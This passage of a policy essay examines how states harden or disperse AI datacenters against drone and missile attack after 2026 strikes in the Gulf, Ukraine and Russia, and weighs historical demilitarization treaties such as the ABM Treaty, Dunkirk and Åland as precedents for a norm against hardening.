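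Dispersal protects the project differently from burial. Suppose a developer divides its chips equally among ten exposed sites, and an attack on each site independently has an 80 percent chance of success. The attacker then has an 11 percent chance of disabling all ten and a 38 percent chance of disabling at least nine. On average, the developer still loses eight sites, so it can probably continue, but at about a fifth of its former speed. The attack would be worthwhile for a rival that wants to delay the project, but not for one that needs to stop it. Ten strikes would also look more like the start of a war than one would.

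### The attacks in the Gulf

Hardening was mostly a theoretical question until March 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon's datacenters in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. According to the American Security Project, this was the first publicly confirmed military attack on datacenters that could run AI. Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to find out whether the United States hosted military and intelligence work there.

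In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin cites an Amazon notice that the strikes damaged the buildings, disrupted their power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept only at two of the sites. Most customers had recovered by then, using backups or moving their data to other regions. Spare capacity elsewhere protected them better than any hardening of the buildings could have.

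In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster under construction near Abu Dhabi. The video included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Stargate UAE is the $30 billion first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus, which G42, an Emirati AI company, is building with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

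Reuters reported in September that the UAE was quietly changing the plan. The original design was a single campus of 26 square kilometers, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* in The Jerusalem Post. Four of Reuters' six unnamed sources said the project would now probably become a network of datacenters across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses and putting some of the facilities underground. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) lists other ideas under discussion, including blast-resistant concrete, electronic jamming, duplicate facilities and space inside mountains for the most sensitive military work.

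Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the project's details were under continuous review. The first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026, so at least part of the project is probably going ahead in its original form. Splitting five gigawatts among ten sites would still leave 500 megawatts at each, more than twice what Lefdal plans. Any computers the UAE puts inside mountains will probably be a small part of the total.

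### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began a series of strikes on datacenters in Kyiv in September. Attacks on September 23 disrupted internet service for about 100,000 households (Nelon, 2026, *Russian Strikes Hit Ukrainian Data Centers, Disrupting Internet for About 100,000 Households*). Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that Russia damaged a Datagroup datacenter on September 25, but the company kept all its services running from backup sites. A strike the next day forced a Cosmonova datacenter to shut down, which interrupted several television channels.

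On September 29, Russia's Defense Ministry announced strikes on two more Kyiv datacenters, according to Xinhua's *Russia strikes 2 Kiev data centers, missile depot in overnight attack* (2026). The next day it announced another strike, on the company De Novo. The state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026) reported the official justification that the site exchanged internet traffic for Ukraine's armed forces. On October 1, the owner of another Kyiv datacenter confirmed that Russia had destroyed it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* (2026).

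Ukraine then attacked Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in what Kyiv called retaliation. Within a few days, Ukrainian drones struck three of the company's six datacenters. A fire stopped all work at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. The other strikes disabled part of a site in the Kaluga region and took one near Vladimir completely offline. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes widespread outages in services that millions of Russians use daily. Ukraine also hit a datacenter that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building in the Saratov region.

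The effect on Russian AI is disputed. Yandex kept three supercomputers at its datacenters, two of them at Sasovo, and used them to train language models. In mid-October, Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) said all three had probably suffered serious fire and smoke damage. Soot might have reached the electronics through cooling systems that draw in outside air. Replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages. On October 26, Yandex said all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The machines were not yet back online. Yandex has a reason to play down its losses, but the earlier report of damage was an estimate by outside specialists.

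If Yandex is right, disabling a datacenter may do less to stop an AI project than it appears to. The company lost the use of three buildings but kept its most valuable hardware and moved it within weeks. Moving the chips from a gigawatt site would be a far larger job, and few buildings could provide enough power and cooling for them. Even so, a government trying to disable a rival's project would need to know whether it had destroyed the chips or only the site.

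The 2026 attacks show that cheap drones can disable large datacenters. The attacks do not test MAIM, because each happened during a war already under way and no attacker claimed to be stopping a bid for superintelligence. Martin notes that Russia is far from the frontier of AI, as much as three to five years behind the United States and China by one Russian estimate.

### Russia's plans to build underground

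Russia's Ministry of Digital Development responded within weeks, approving recommendations in October for protecting datacenters from air attack. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) explains that the recommendations sort critical sites into three categories. The highest, K1, covers sites where damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. New K1 datacenters should be underground or in bunkers, with protection for their cooling and power as well as their servers. Owners of existing datacenters should make them less visible from the air and surround them with layers of defenses. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) adds that these defenses could include electronic warfare equipment. The recommendations apply to both private and state-owned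 sites.

Only the simplest measures are known to be in place. Operators had begun putting up anti-drone netting by late October, after another attack hit datacenters belonging to the tax service. The Insider reports that carrying out the recommendations could raise providers' prices by up to 10 percent. That is cheap compared with the estimates for burying a frontier datacenter, probably because most operators would not have to move underground.

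Rostelecom, a state-owned telecommunications company, plans to go further by building datacenters underground. It is discussing a joint project with Nornickel, a mining company with experience in excavation and underground safety. Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) cites sources who said that burial could protect a site from drones and certain missile strikes. But a source at Rostelecom described burial as the last of three levels of protection, after backup copies at another site and the dispersal of computing across several regions, which is the order their costs would suggest.

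On November 12 the minister, Maksut Shadaev, said that datacenters plainly needed to "dig in" and that he would rather see them go underground than abroad. Life.ru, a news site that his ministry helps to fund, reports in *Минцифры предложило переносить российские дата-центры под землю* (2026) that he announced neither a requirement nor a deadline. But Savenko's *Российские серверы предлагают увести под землю, чтобы не отдавать их зарубежным площадкам* (2026) reports that he said work on specific projects had begun. Shadaev estimated that about 80 percent of Russia's datacenters were in Moscow, where electricity is running short. Russia therefore has both an economic and a military reason to disperse them.

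### Proposals in the United States

American interest in buried computing is at an earlier stage. In October, ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) described a partnership between two companies that hope to supply the armed forces. Traysar has a truck-mounted drilling machine for building underground, and Armada makes portable datacenters, which the US Navy has used in an exercise. They want to link many small buried sites so that no critical task depends on any one of them. So far they have announced only that they will explore the idea. Armada's largest module uses 10 megawatts, so matching the computing hardware at Colossus 2 would take about 125 of them. Such a network might help an army run AI in wartime, but it is too small to replace a frontier datacenter.

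Most American proposals are about coordination and everyday security. The American Security Project wants the government to make AI datacenters the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector, which would make one agency responsible for protecting them. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group ARI, calls for the same status for the whole AI sector, including developers and chipmakers. These proposals respond to threats that include hackers, disloyal employees, faulty or compromised parts from abroad, and protesters with homemade explosives. No general federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI datacenters.

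The American Security Project estimates that cyber and physical defenses will require $2 billion or more in spending by 2030, which is less than 5 percent of the cost of a single gigawatt site. That could pay for guards, fences and better network security across the industry, but not for burying even one frontier datacenter. Its advice on redundancy could cost much more to follow, because a fully fault-tolerant design duplicates the power, cooling and AI hardware, which would roughly double the cost of a site.

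In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements. They gave the highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, though it was not among their ten most cost-effective options. Such a strategy could undermine MAIM without any construction if it relied on threats of severe retaliation.

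### What would stop a great power

A measure that protects a datacenter from drones may do little against a state with many accurate missiles. The table shows how far each measure had progressed by early December 2026 and what it would probably achieve.

| Measure | Progress | Against drones and small groups | Against a great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-drone netting | In place at some Russian sites | Stops some small drones | Almost no protection |
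| Jamming and air defenses | Russia recommends jamming; the UAE is considering both | Can stop much of a raid | Raise the cost of an attack but can be overwhelmed |
| Backup sites | In use in Ukraine and by Amazon's customers | Keep essential services running | Save data and models but replace little computing power |
| Dispersal | Rostelecom includes it in its protection plans; the UAE will probably adopt it | Limits the damage from any one attack | Forces the attacker to hit more sites |
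| Concrete and shallow bunkers | Russia recommends bunkers; the UAE is discussing both | Strong protection | Stop some missiles but not the heaviest weapons |
| Deep burial | The UAE is discussing mountain sites | Very strong protection for the computers | Could save the chips but not the equipment above ground |

Hendrycks and colleagues write that datacenters above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver. This may be slightly too strong, since Ukraine says its American-made Patriot batteries have shot down Russian Kinzhal missiles, which Russia calls hypersonic. But a battery protects a limited area with a limited number of interceptors, and an attacker can choose when to strike and how many missiles to send. Air defenses would probably lead a great power to use more missiles rather than give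 up.

Deep burial is the only measure in the table that could by itself protect the chips from nearly all conventional weapons. It would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees, and the lines, pipes and entrances would remain exposed. The owner could reduce the remaining risks with spare equipment, its own power supply and a second site. With such a combination, the project might survive one limited strike, and an attacker would then have to keep attacking or give up. No country is publicly known to be building a frontier datacenter this way.

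### Hardening against someone else

The UAE wants to protect its datacenters from Iran, and Russia wants to protect its own from Ukraine. American think tanks worry about hackers, insiders and extremists as well as rival states. These concerns have little to do with a pact between the United States and China, but a bunker protects against any attacker whose weapons cannot penetrate it. A distant rival can see that a datacenter has been hardened but cannot tell which attacker the owner is worried about.

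Stargate UAE is the hardest case for a norm against hardening. Iran has damaged datacenters in the country and threatened this one by name, so the UAE has a good reason to protect it. But the campus is due to hold advanced American chips, which the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China to get. If some of those chips were housed inside a mountain, China could reasonably conclude that the United States had gained a protected place to train AI, even if the idea was entirely Emirati. A norm that covered only American and Chinese territory would allow this, but extending it to their partners would mean asking the UAE to stay exposed to Iran, which would have promised nothing in return.

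Russia's plans should worry other powers less because its AI industry is far behind. A bunker that protects government databases or a small supercomputer doesn't give anyone a path to superintelligence. A datacenter's computing power therefore matters as much as how well it is protected, and a norm that applied only to frontier datacenters would not cover most Russian sites.

Some protection is too weak to alarm a great power. Nets and jammers can defeat cheap drones but would hardly affect a salvo of ballistic missiles, so an owner could install them without making a rival's threat less believable. But this protection is not enough everywhere. The UAE needs defenses against both drones and ballistic missiles because Iran has both, and a battery that can intercept an Iranian missile might also intercept a Chinese one.

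The wars of 2026 have also made burial easier to justify, since owners can cite Amazon's lost data, the fires at Yandex and official advice from Moscow. If Rostelecom and Nornickel build successful underground sites, other companies could copy their designs and hire experienced people, which would make burial cheaper and faster. Rivals would then find it harder to tell whether a buried datacenter was an ordinary precaution or part of a secret bid for superintelligence.

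## Treaties that kept states unfortified or undefended

Rival governments have several times agreed to leave something valuable unprotected. The closest precedent for a norm on datacenters is the 1972 ABM Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up defending nearly all their territory against missiles. Earlier treaties banned fortifications at a French port and on islands in the Baltic and the Pacific, and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty banned them in Antarctica.

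### Why the superpowers limited their defenses

The Soviet Union began building an antimissile system around Moscow in 1962 or 1963. It planned 128 interceptors but had completed only 64 by about 1970, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002). American officials expected each side to respond to the other's interceptors by building more missiles, at great cost and with no gain in safety. When Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, made this argument against missile defense to Premier Alexei Kosygin in June 1967, Kosygin was indignant that anyone should object to a country protecting itself, but his government signed a treaty based on the same argument in 1972.

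The ABM Treaty was more acceptable because interceptors were easy to overwhelm. An American Poseidon submarine of the 1970s carried 16 missiles with about ten warheads each, enough to exhaust 100 interceptors even if every interceptor hit. The preamble, reproduced in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, gives the official reasoning that limits on defenses would help curb the race in offensive weapons and make nuclear war less likely.

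The first prediction did not come true for a long time, as both sides kept adding strategic warheads until well into the 1980s. Some American conservatives also doubted that the treaty had restrained Moscow's work on defenses. Fisher (1989) argued in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* that this work had barely slowed. But neither country built a nationwide defense while the treaty was in force.

### What the ABM Treaty banned

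Article I prohibited a defense of the whole country and "a base for such a defense," meaning groundwork that a state could quickly expand. Each side could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. The areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not merge into a regional shield. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area per side. The Soviet Union kept its system at Moscow. The United States chose a site in North Dakota but shut it down in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

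Much of the treaty's detail concerned radars. A factory can make interceptors out of sight, but a radar powerful enough to guide them takes years to build and is as big as an office block. Limiting radars therefore gave each side a long warning if the other began to prepare a wider defense. Both countries still wanted radars to warn them of an attack, so the treaty allowed new ones for that purpose, but only on the edge of the country and facing outward. There they could detect incoming missiles but would be little help in defending the interior.

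Other clauses closed loopholes in the limits. The restrictions covered both equipment under construction and finished systems. Neither side could develop, test or deploy antimissile systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, or upgrade anti-aircraft missiles to stop ballistic ones. Neither could transfer its systems to other states or deploy them abroad. A norm on datacenters would need a similar clause to cover American chips in the Emirates.

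Each government verified compliance through national technical means, chiefly satellites, rather than inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. However, the promise about concealment did not require changes to "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices." This exception mattered little when the main concern was enormous radars. In an agreement on datacenters, the same wording would exempt the roofs under which companies already do most of their work.

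The treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet delegates could privately question each other's conduct and volunteer information. In 1975, the United States asked about an air-defense radar that the Soviet Union had apparently been using to track missiles in flight, and the activity stopped. Many complaints arose where the treaty's terms were unclear, so the two governments negotiated further definitions, including one of testing "in ABM mode," as Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) describes. An American government summary reproduced by FAS reports that every Soviet activity the United States raised had either ceased or turned out to be acceptable once Moscow supplied more information, although one case took six years.

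### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983 American intelligence identified a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. A press report in the CIA's files, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, put the complex at 479 feet by 288 feet (146 by 88 meters). It was more than 450 miles (720 kilometers) from the nearest border and pointed northeast, across Soviet territory. Satellites could establish the radar's location and direction, the two facts that mattered under the treaty, but not its purpose. American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide defense, and in 1984 the Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation. Moscow replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

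Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) retells an account by two former Soviet arms control experts, who said that Soviet planners built the Krasnoyarsk radar to warn of missiles coming from the northeast. Building at a legal site, such as one near Norilsk in the Arctic, would have meant working in brutal weather with no infrastructure. Defense minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff preferred the cheaper site inland. They had a cover story ready and did not foresee how much political trouble their choice would cause.

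Soviet officials knew the story was weak. Katayev (1986), a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced the interior. In public, Soviet negotiators accused the United States in return. George Washington University's *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, a Soviet position paper, complains that the United States had put a new radar at Thule in Greenland, outside American territory. The United States maintained that it was modernizing an older station there, which the treaty permitted.

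In 1987 Moscow let American congressmen visit Krasnoyarsk. They found an unfinished building and doubted that it could guide interceptors, but an early-warning radar in that position was also illegal, so the dispute continued. A review meeting in Geneva broke up in 1988 after the Soviet side refused to dismantle the radar. The United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until it was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Moscow offered to turn the site into a space research center and transferred it to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become largely a matter of "face."

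To make it easier for the Soviet Union to back down, American diplomats looked for a compromise. A memo in the Office of the Historian's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, salvage part of its investment and join the United States in a statement about the treaty. In September 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, told Secretary of State James Baker that the radar was for early warning and would be dismantled. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that a month later he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had openly violated the treaty.

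Because the rule was precise, the United States could prove the breach even though it had probably misjudged the radar's purpose. It could also withhold further arms agreements, which Mikhail Gorbachev wanted. But the dispute could last six years only because the radar posed no urgent threat. It was unfinished, it had no nationwide network of interceptors to guide, and Krepon notes that either side could quickly have destroyed such installations in a war. A government that thought its rival was two years from superintelligence would not wait six years to settle a dispute over a suspicious bunker.

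### Missile defense research and the American withdrawal

The United States also put the treaty under strain. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on defenses that might include lasers and other weapons in space. Article V prohibited developing or testing space-based systems. But Agreed Statement D, which was attached to the treaty, provided that the parties would discuss how to limit any systems they created based on "other physical principles."

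In October 1985, 13 years after the ABM Treaty was signed, the Reagan administration adopted a new interpretation of it. Under this interpretation, Article V covered only the kinds of technology in use in 1972, so the United States could test lasers in space and would have to consult Moscow only before deploying them. Under the older interpretation, Article V covered every kind of technology, so it banned such tests, and Statement D only extended the treaty's limits to futuristic systems at fixed sites on land. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and rejected the new interpretation, and Congress refused to pay for tests that depended on it. The Clinton administration dropped the new interpretation in 1993.

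The treaty did not ban defenses against shorter-range missiles, but a good enough defense of troops in the field might also stop some long-range missiles. In 1997 American and Russian negotiators agreed to permit interceptors that flew no faster than three kilometers per second, provided neither side tested them against targets faster than five. The agreement never took effect, because President Clinton did not submit it to the Senate. Its method would still be useful to anyone trying to permit air defenses against drones or Iranian missiles but not against a great power's missiles, because test speeds are easier to observe than what a defense is intended to stop.

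Article XV let either party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests." President George W. Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001, and the United States withdrew on June 13, 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. He argued that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, such as North Korea. Russia had not given him a reason to leave. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The treaty allowed 100, but it would have prohibited these because of their locations and because they protected the whole country.

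The treaty lasted almost 30 years between the countries it was designed for, then ended because of countries that had never joined. A non-hardening norm would face the same problem from the start, since some datacenter owners already want protection from Iran or Ukraine.

### Dunkirk

*Territorial Disarmament in Northern Europe* (Chillaud 2006) notes that for most of history victors imposed bans on fortification as sanctions. Dunkirk, on the Channel coast, is a well-documented example. French privateers based there preyed on foreign shipping, and Britain demanded an end to the base when it made peace with Louis XIV.

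Article IX of the 1713 Treaty of Utrecht required France to raze Dunkirk's fortifications, fill in its harbor and level the sluices that kept the harbor clear (PrimaryDocuments.ca, *Treaty of Utrecht, 31 March-11 April 1713*). France had to pay for the work, finish within five months and never repair what it destroyed. British troops held the town as security. Four commissaries, including an engineer, supervised the demolition on site, according to The National Archives' *Secretaries of State*.

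Even so, France found a way around the ban almost immediately. While an English commissioner watched workers fill in the old harbor, 22 battalions dug a 6,600-meter canal to a new outlet at nearby Mardyck, with locks big enough for 70-gun warships (Moreel 2024, *Une idee sociale de Louis XIV*). The treaty had named the harbor of Dunkirk, and Mardyck was a different place. France gave way only in 1717, when its new ruler wanted an alliance with Britain. By that July, workers were destroying the Mardyck locks while new British inspectors watched.

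Britain kept engineers in or around Dunkirk until the 1740s. In 1719 they reported a plan to reconnect the old harbor with the sea. They later reported attempts to deepen the Mardyck canal and, in the 1730s, a new port down the coast at Gravelines. The ban was troublesome to enforce, but it had some effect. The Royal Collection Trust's *Map of Dunkirk, 1743*, made 30 years after the treaty, shows the old walls only as outlines and new entrenchments at the planning stage.

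After a new war, the peace of 1748 weakened the ban by letting France keep Dunkirk's landward defenses. Five years later the Duke of Newcastle, a senior British minister, complained that the French were repairing the fortifications, "or seeming to do it." *British Diplomatic Instructions 1689-1789* (Legg, 1934) calls Dunkirk "a constant sore" in relations between Britain and France.

Britain won the next war and renewed the ban in 1763, but this time the treaty required some provision for clean air and the health of Dunkirk's inhabitants. The sluices drained the low-lying land around the town, so France had a civilian reason to keep works that also scoured the harbor. Two engineers reported in 1767 that all the works could be removed if not for this clause, and that the French were exploiting it, according to The National Archives' *Observations on the present situation of the work at Dunkirk*.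 Datacenter operators could make many similar excuses, since a buried water pipe or a second power supply can be sound engineering as well as protection.

In 1783, after a war in which France had helped the American colonies win independence, Britain agreed to abolish every treaty article on Dunkirk since 1713. Legg found that British negotiators did not resist this. The ban had lasted 70 years on paper, but it was stronger when Britain did well in war and weaker when it did badly. Dunkirk's merchants did well despite the ban. IMHA's *Le trafic dunkerquois au XVIIIe siècle (1729–1792)* (2025), a notice of a history of the port, describes spectacular growth in its trade.

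### The Åland Islands

The Åland Islands lie between Sweden and Finland, at the entrance to the Gulf of Bothnia. They belonged to Russia in 1854, when British and French forces captured and destroyed a fortress that Russia was building there, during the Crimean War. In a convention that was part of the 1856 peace settlement, Britain and France made Russia promise not to fortify the islands or keep any military or naval establishment on them. The convention did not provide for inspection.

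Russia kept the promise for almost 60 years, then built batteries on the islands during the First World War, when Britain and France were its allies and did not want to object. After the war the islands came under Finnish rule, and in 1921 ten states signed a new convention that again banned fortifications and also made the islands neutral in wartime. Hannikainen (1994) traces the treaties that followed.

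Article 7 of the 1921 convention lets Finland defend the demilitarized Åland islands if a sudden attack endangers their neutrality, taking the measures needed to "check and repulse the aggressor," as The Northern Voices' *170 Years Without a Garrison* explains. Finland sent troops there during the Winter War of 1939–40, and none of the convention's parties protested. A treaty with the Soviet Union then required Finland to demilitarize the islands again and allowed Moscow to keep a consulate there to check compliance. Russia still has this right, and the islands remain demilitarized even though Finland joined NATO in 2023.

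The claim that Åland has gone 170 years without a garrison is an exaggeration, because states broke or suspended the ban on fortifying the islands in both world wars, then restored it. The ban survived because Finland and Sweden each preferred undefended islands to a base controlled by another state, Russia wanted the same, and the islanders, who number about 25,000, came to value their status. Wartime exceptions did little lasting harm because Finland could remove guns and troops afterward, but a datacenter that a state buried during an emergency would probably stay buried.

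Norway and Sweden also agreed to dismantle forts along part of their border and keep a neutral zone there when they separated peacefully in 1905. Chillaud dates the arrangement from 1905 to 1993. By then, neither country had feared the other for generations.

### Fortifications in the Pacific

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to limit the total tonnage of its largest warships to 60 percent of the American or British total. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to turn their Pacific islands into bases from which to challenge Japan. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes this trade.

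Article XIX of the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922, The World and Japan Database) froze fortifications and naval bases in listed territories as they stood on the day of signature. No party could build new bases there, strengthen coastal defenses or expand facilities for repairing warships, though all could replace worn-out equipment. The list covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong, Taiwan and several Japanese island chains, but not Hawaii or the Japanese home islands. Britain's part of the list covered only possessions east of 110 degrees east, which excluded Singapore, where Britain later built a large base.

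The treaty had no provision for inspection. The ban on fortifications lasted only as long as the naval limits. Japan came to resent its lower ratio and gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The United States was slow to build defenses once the ban ended, and in 1939 Congress refused to pay for a major harbor project at Guam. Japan captured the island in December 1941, within days of entering the war. Weak defenses had reassured Japan in the 1920s, but they also made its conquests easier once it decided to fight. A state that leaves its datacenters exposed would take the same risk, because it could not bury them in time if its rival's aims changed.

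### Japan's mandated islands

Article XIX did not cover the islands Japan had taken from Germany in the First World War, including the Marianas, the Carolines and the Marshalls. Japan governed these under a League of Nations mandate that prohibited fortifications and bases, but not ordinary harbor works. The League's Permanent Mandates Commission, a panel of experts in Geneva, read Japan's annual reports and questioned its delegates, but could not send inspectors to the islands.

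In January 1933 the commission still accepted Japan's denial that it meant to build a naval base, and the Manawatu Times (1933) called the affair a short-lived scare. Two years later Christian Lange, a Norwegian delegate to the League's Assembly, found Japan's explanations unconvincing because Japan was spending more on harbors than civilian traffic could need. Japan insisted that the works were "purely economic and civil," according to the Auckland Star's *Menace of Mandates* (1935). Price's *Japan's Island Wall* quotes the commission's own remark that the ports' cost was out of proportion to the trade passing through them.

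Commission members suggested that Japan could easily show its sincerity by letting foreign ships call at the islands and inspect them. The Japanese delegate did not reply, according to a report in the newspaper archive Papers Past. At a later sitting they questioned him for five hours, but he still did not explain why foreign destroyers could not enter the enlarged harbors at Saipan and Palau. In 1936, *Japanese Mandates*, also in Papers Past, reported that a German businessman who went to one of the islands for his health had complained that police watched him day and night.

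By then Japan had left the League. It kept the islands, arguing that it had received them from the wartime Allies rather than the League, according to press accounts in the Office of the Historian's records. The Japanese navy turned them into bases in the last years before it attacked Pearl Harbor.

Historians who studied the Japanese records have generally concluded that little clearly military construction took place before about 1939. If so, the suspicions of 1935 were mostly premature, and an inspection might have allayed them. Instead, Japan's secrecy led foreign navies to believe it was cheating when it probably was not, and later hid the real breach. Similarly, a government that spends heavily on an ambiguous civilian project such as a datacenter and lets nobody in can expect others to assume the worst.

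### Antarctica

When twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, the continent had almost no military installations to dismantle. They agreed to use it only for peaceful purposes. Article I prohibits military bases, fortifications, maneuvers and weapons tests, though armed forces may supply and staff scientific stations. The treaty also set aside the parties' competing territorial claims, so that no state needed a garrison to support its claim.

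Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty provides for unusually open inspection. Each original party, and each later party that does substantial research in Antarctica, can appoint observers, who may enter any station at any time and inspect its buildings, equipment and supplies. Observers may also inspect ships and aircraft at unloading points. Governments must announce their expeditions and stations in advance. The parties have carried out dozens of inspections since the early 1960s.

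The Antarctic Treaty is still in force, and nobody has publicly established that a state has fortified Antarctica. Compliance is harder to verify when equipment has both civilian and military uses. For example, some Western analysts suspect that satellite dishes at Chinese research stations could also serve China's armed forces, and an observer cannot easily rule this out by looking at a dish.

Countries could accept such broad access, even by Cold War rivals, because their stations held few secrets. Datacenter owners have much more to hide, including model weights worth billions of dollars, so they would find the same right of entry far harder to accept.

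### What the agreements had in common

| Agreement | What it banned | Who checked | How long it held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunkirk, 1713 | Fortifications, the harbor and its sluices | British commissaries and engineers in the town | 70 years, with repeated evasion | Britain gave it up after the war of American independence |
| Åland, 1856 | Fortifications and military establishments | Nobody at first; a Soviet, later Russian, consulate from 1940 | 170 years, with breaks in both world wars | Still in force |
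| Article XIX, 1922 | New or stronger bases on listed Pacific territories | No agreed checks | About 13 years from ratification | Japan left the naval treaty |
| Japan's mandated islands, 1920 | Fortifications and bases | A commission in Geneva, without inspection | Probably almost 20 years | Japan built bases before the Pacific war |
| Antarctica, 1959 | Bases, fortifications, maneuvers and weapons tests | Observers from the parties, with free access | 65 years since it took effect | Still in force |
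| ABM Treaty, 1972 | A nationwide missile defense | Each side's satellites, with a joint commission | Almost 30 years, with one major proven breach | The United States withdrew over threats from other states |

How much governments wanted the forbidden works explains more about which agreements lasted than checking does. Dunkirk had the most intrusive supervision of the older cases, yet France constantly evaded the terms, while the Åland agreement had no supervision for its first 84 years. No government badly wanted a fort in Antarctica, and the United States voluntarily closed its only antimissile site. When governments did come to want the works, they abandoned the limits. Russia fortified Åland during the First World War, and the United States announced in 2001 that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

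Hardening fails this test because an owner with a $40 billion campus and hostile drones in range has an obvious use for protection, and a state that hoped for lasting dominance from superintelligence would value that protection far more. This is another reason to allow cheap defenses and ban only deep burial, which few companies would choose for themselves.

Visibility mattered most where a breach would have been dangerous. American satellites could measure the Krasnoyarsk radar and see which way it faced, and ships off Dunkirk could easily see a new harbor. An ordinary frontier datacenter is just as conspicuous. But the ABM Treaty's designers could restrict large radars, which were essential to a nationwide defense and impossible to hide. Hardening has no single component like this, because burial, dispersal and spare capacity leave different traces, and some leave very few.

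A related problem is that datacenters would leave less time to settle disputes. A breach of the ABM Treaty would have taken many years to produce a usable defense, which left time for complaints, denials and summit meetings. A frontier datacenter can be built in under three years. Burying one takes much longer, but the work might still be well advanced by the end of a six-year dispute.

The more durable agreements also rested on a balance that the parties could accept. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other and knew that the other's defenses would not change this. The ban on fortifying Dunkirk lasted only as long as Britain could insist on it, and Japan abandoned Article XIX together with the naval ratio it had come to see as humiliating. The United States and China have no agreed balance in AI. The American industry is larger and has more duplication, so the same strike would probably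 destroy a bigger share of China's capacity. China might therefore see a promise of equal exposure as unequal, while the United States might object that its lead gives it more to lose.

Almost all these agreements covered works that had one purpose and belonged to a government. A king could order his engineers to demolish a wall, and companies had no commercial use for antimissile interceptors. Datacenters are commercial property, and their use is mostly civilian. Their owners' customers, lenders and insurers may demand more protection, and a government that had promised other states to limit hardening would need domestic laws to bind the owners. It might also have to compensate them for damage to unprotected buildings.

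The few older cases that involved civilian works are discouraging. France could cite drainage as a reason to keep its sluices at Dunkirk, and Japan could cite trade as a reason to enlarge its harbors in the Pacific. These reasons were partly genuine, which made them hard to refute. Outsiders could question the scale of the work, as the Mandates Commission did, but could not establish its purpose without access. Most datacenter cases would be ambiguous in the same way.

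## Whether an unwritten understanding would hold

The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defense by treaty, but they also showed restraint several times without signing anything. In 1960 Schelling pointed out that American bombers on patrol seemed to stay behind certain lines, and that neither superpower jammed the other's military communications. Nobody had negotiated these rules, and each side apparently followed them because it expected the other to do the same.

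### How rivals bargain through their actions

Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, say a state bargains tacitly when it tries to influence another state's policy through its own behavior rather than through diplomatic exchanges. One government holds back, watches whether its rival does too, and keeps holding back only if the rival does. This works only if both governments have the same understanding of what is off limits, can tell when it is violated, and have time to respond before a violation does serious harm.

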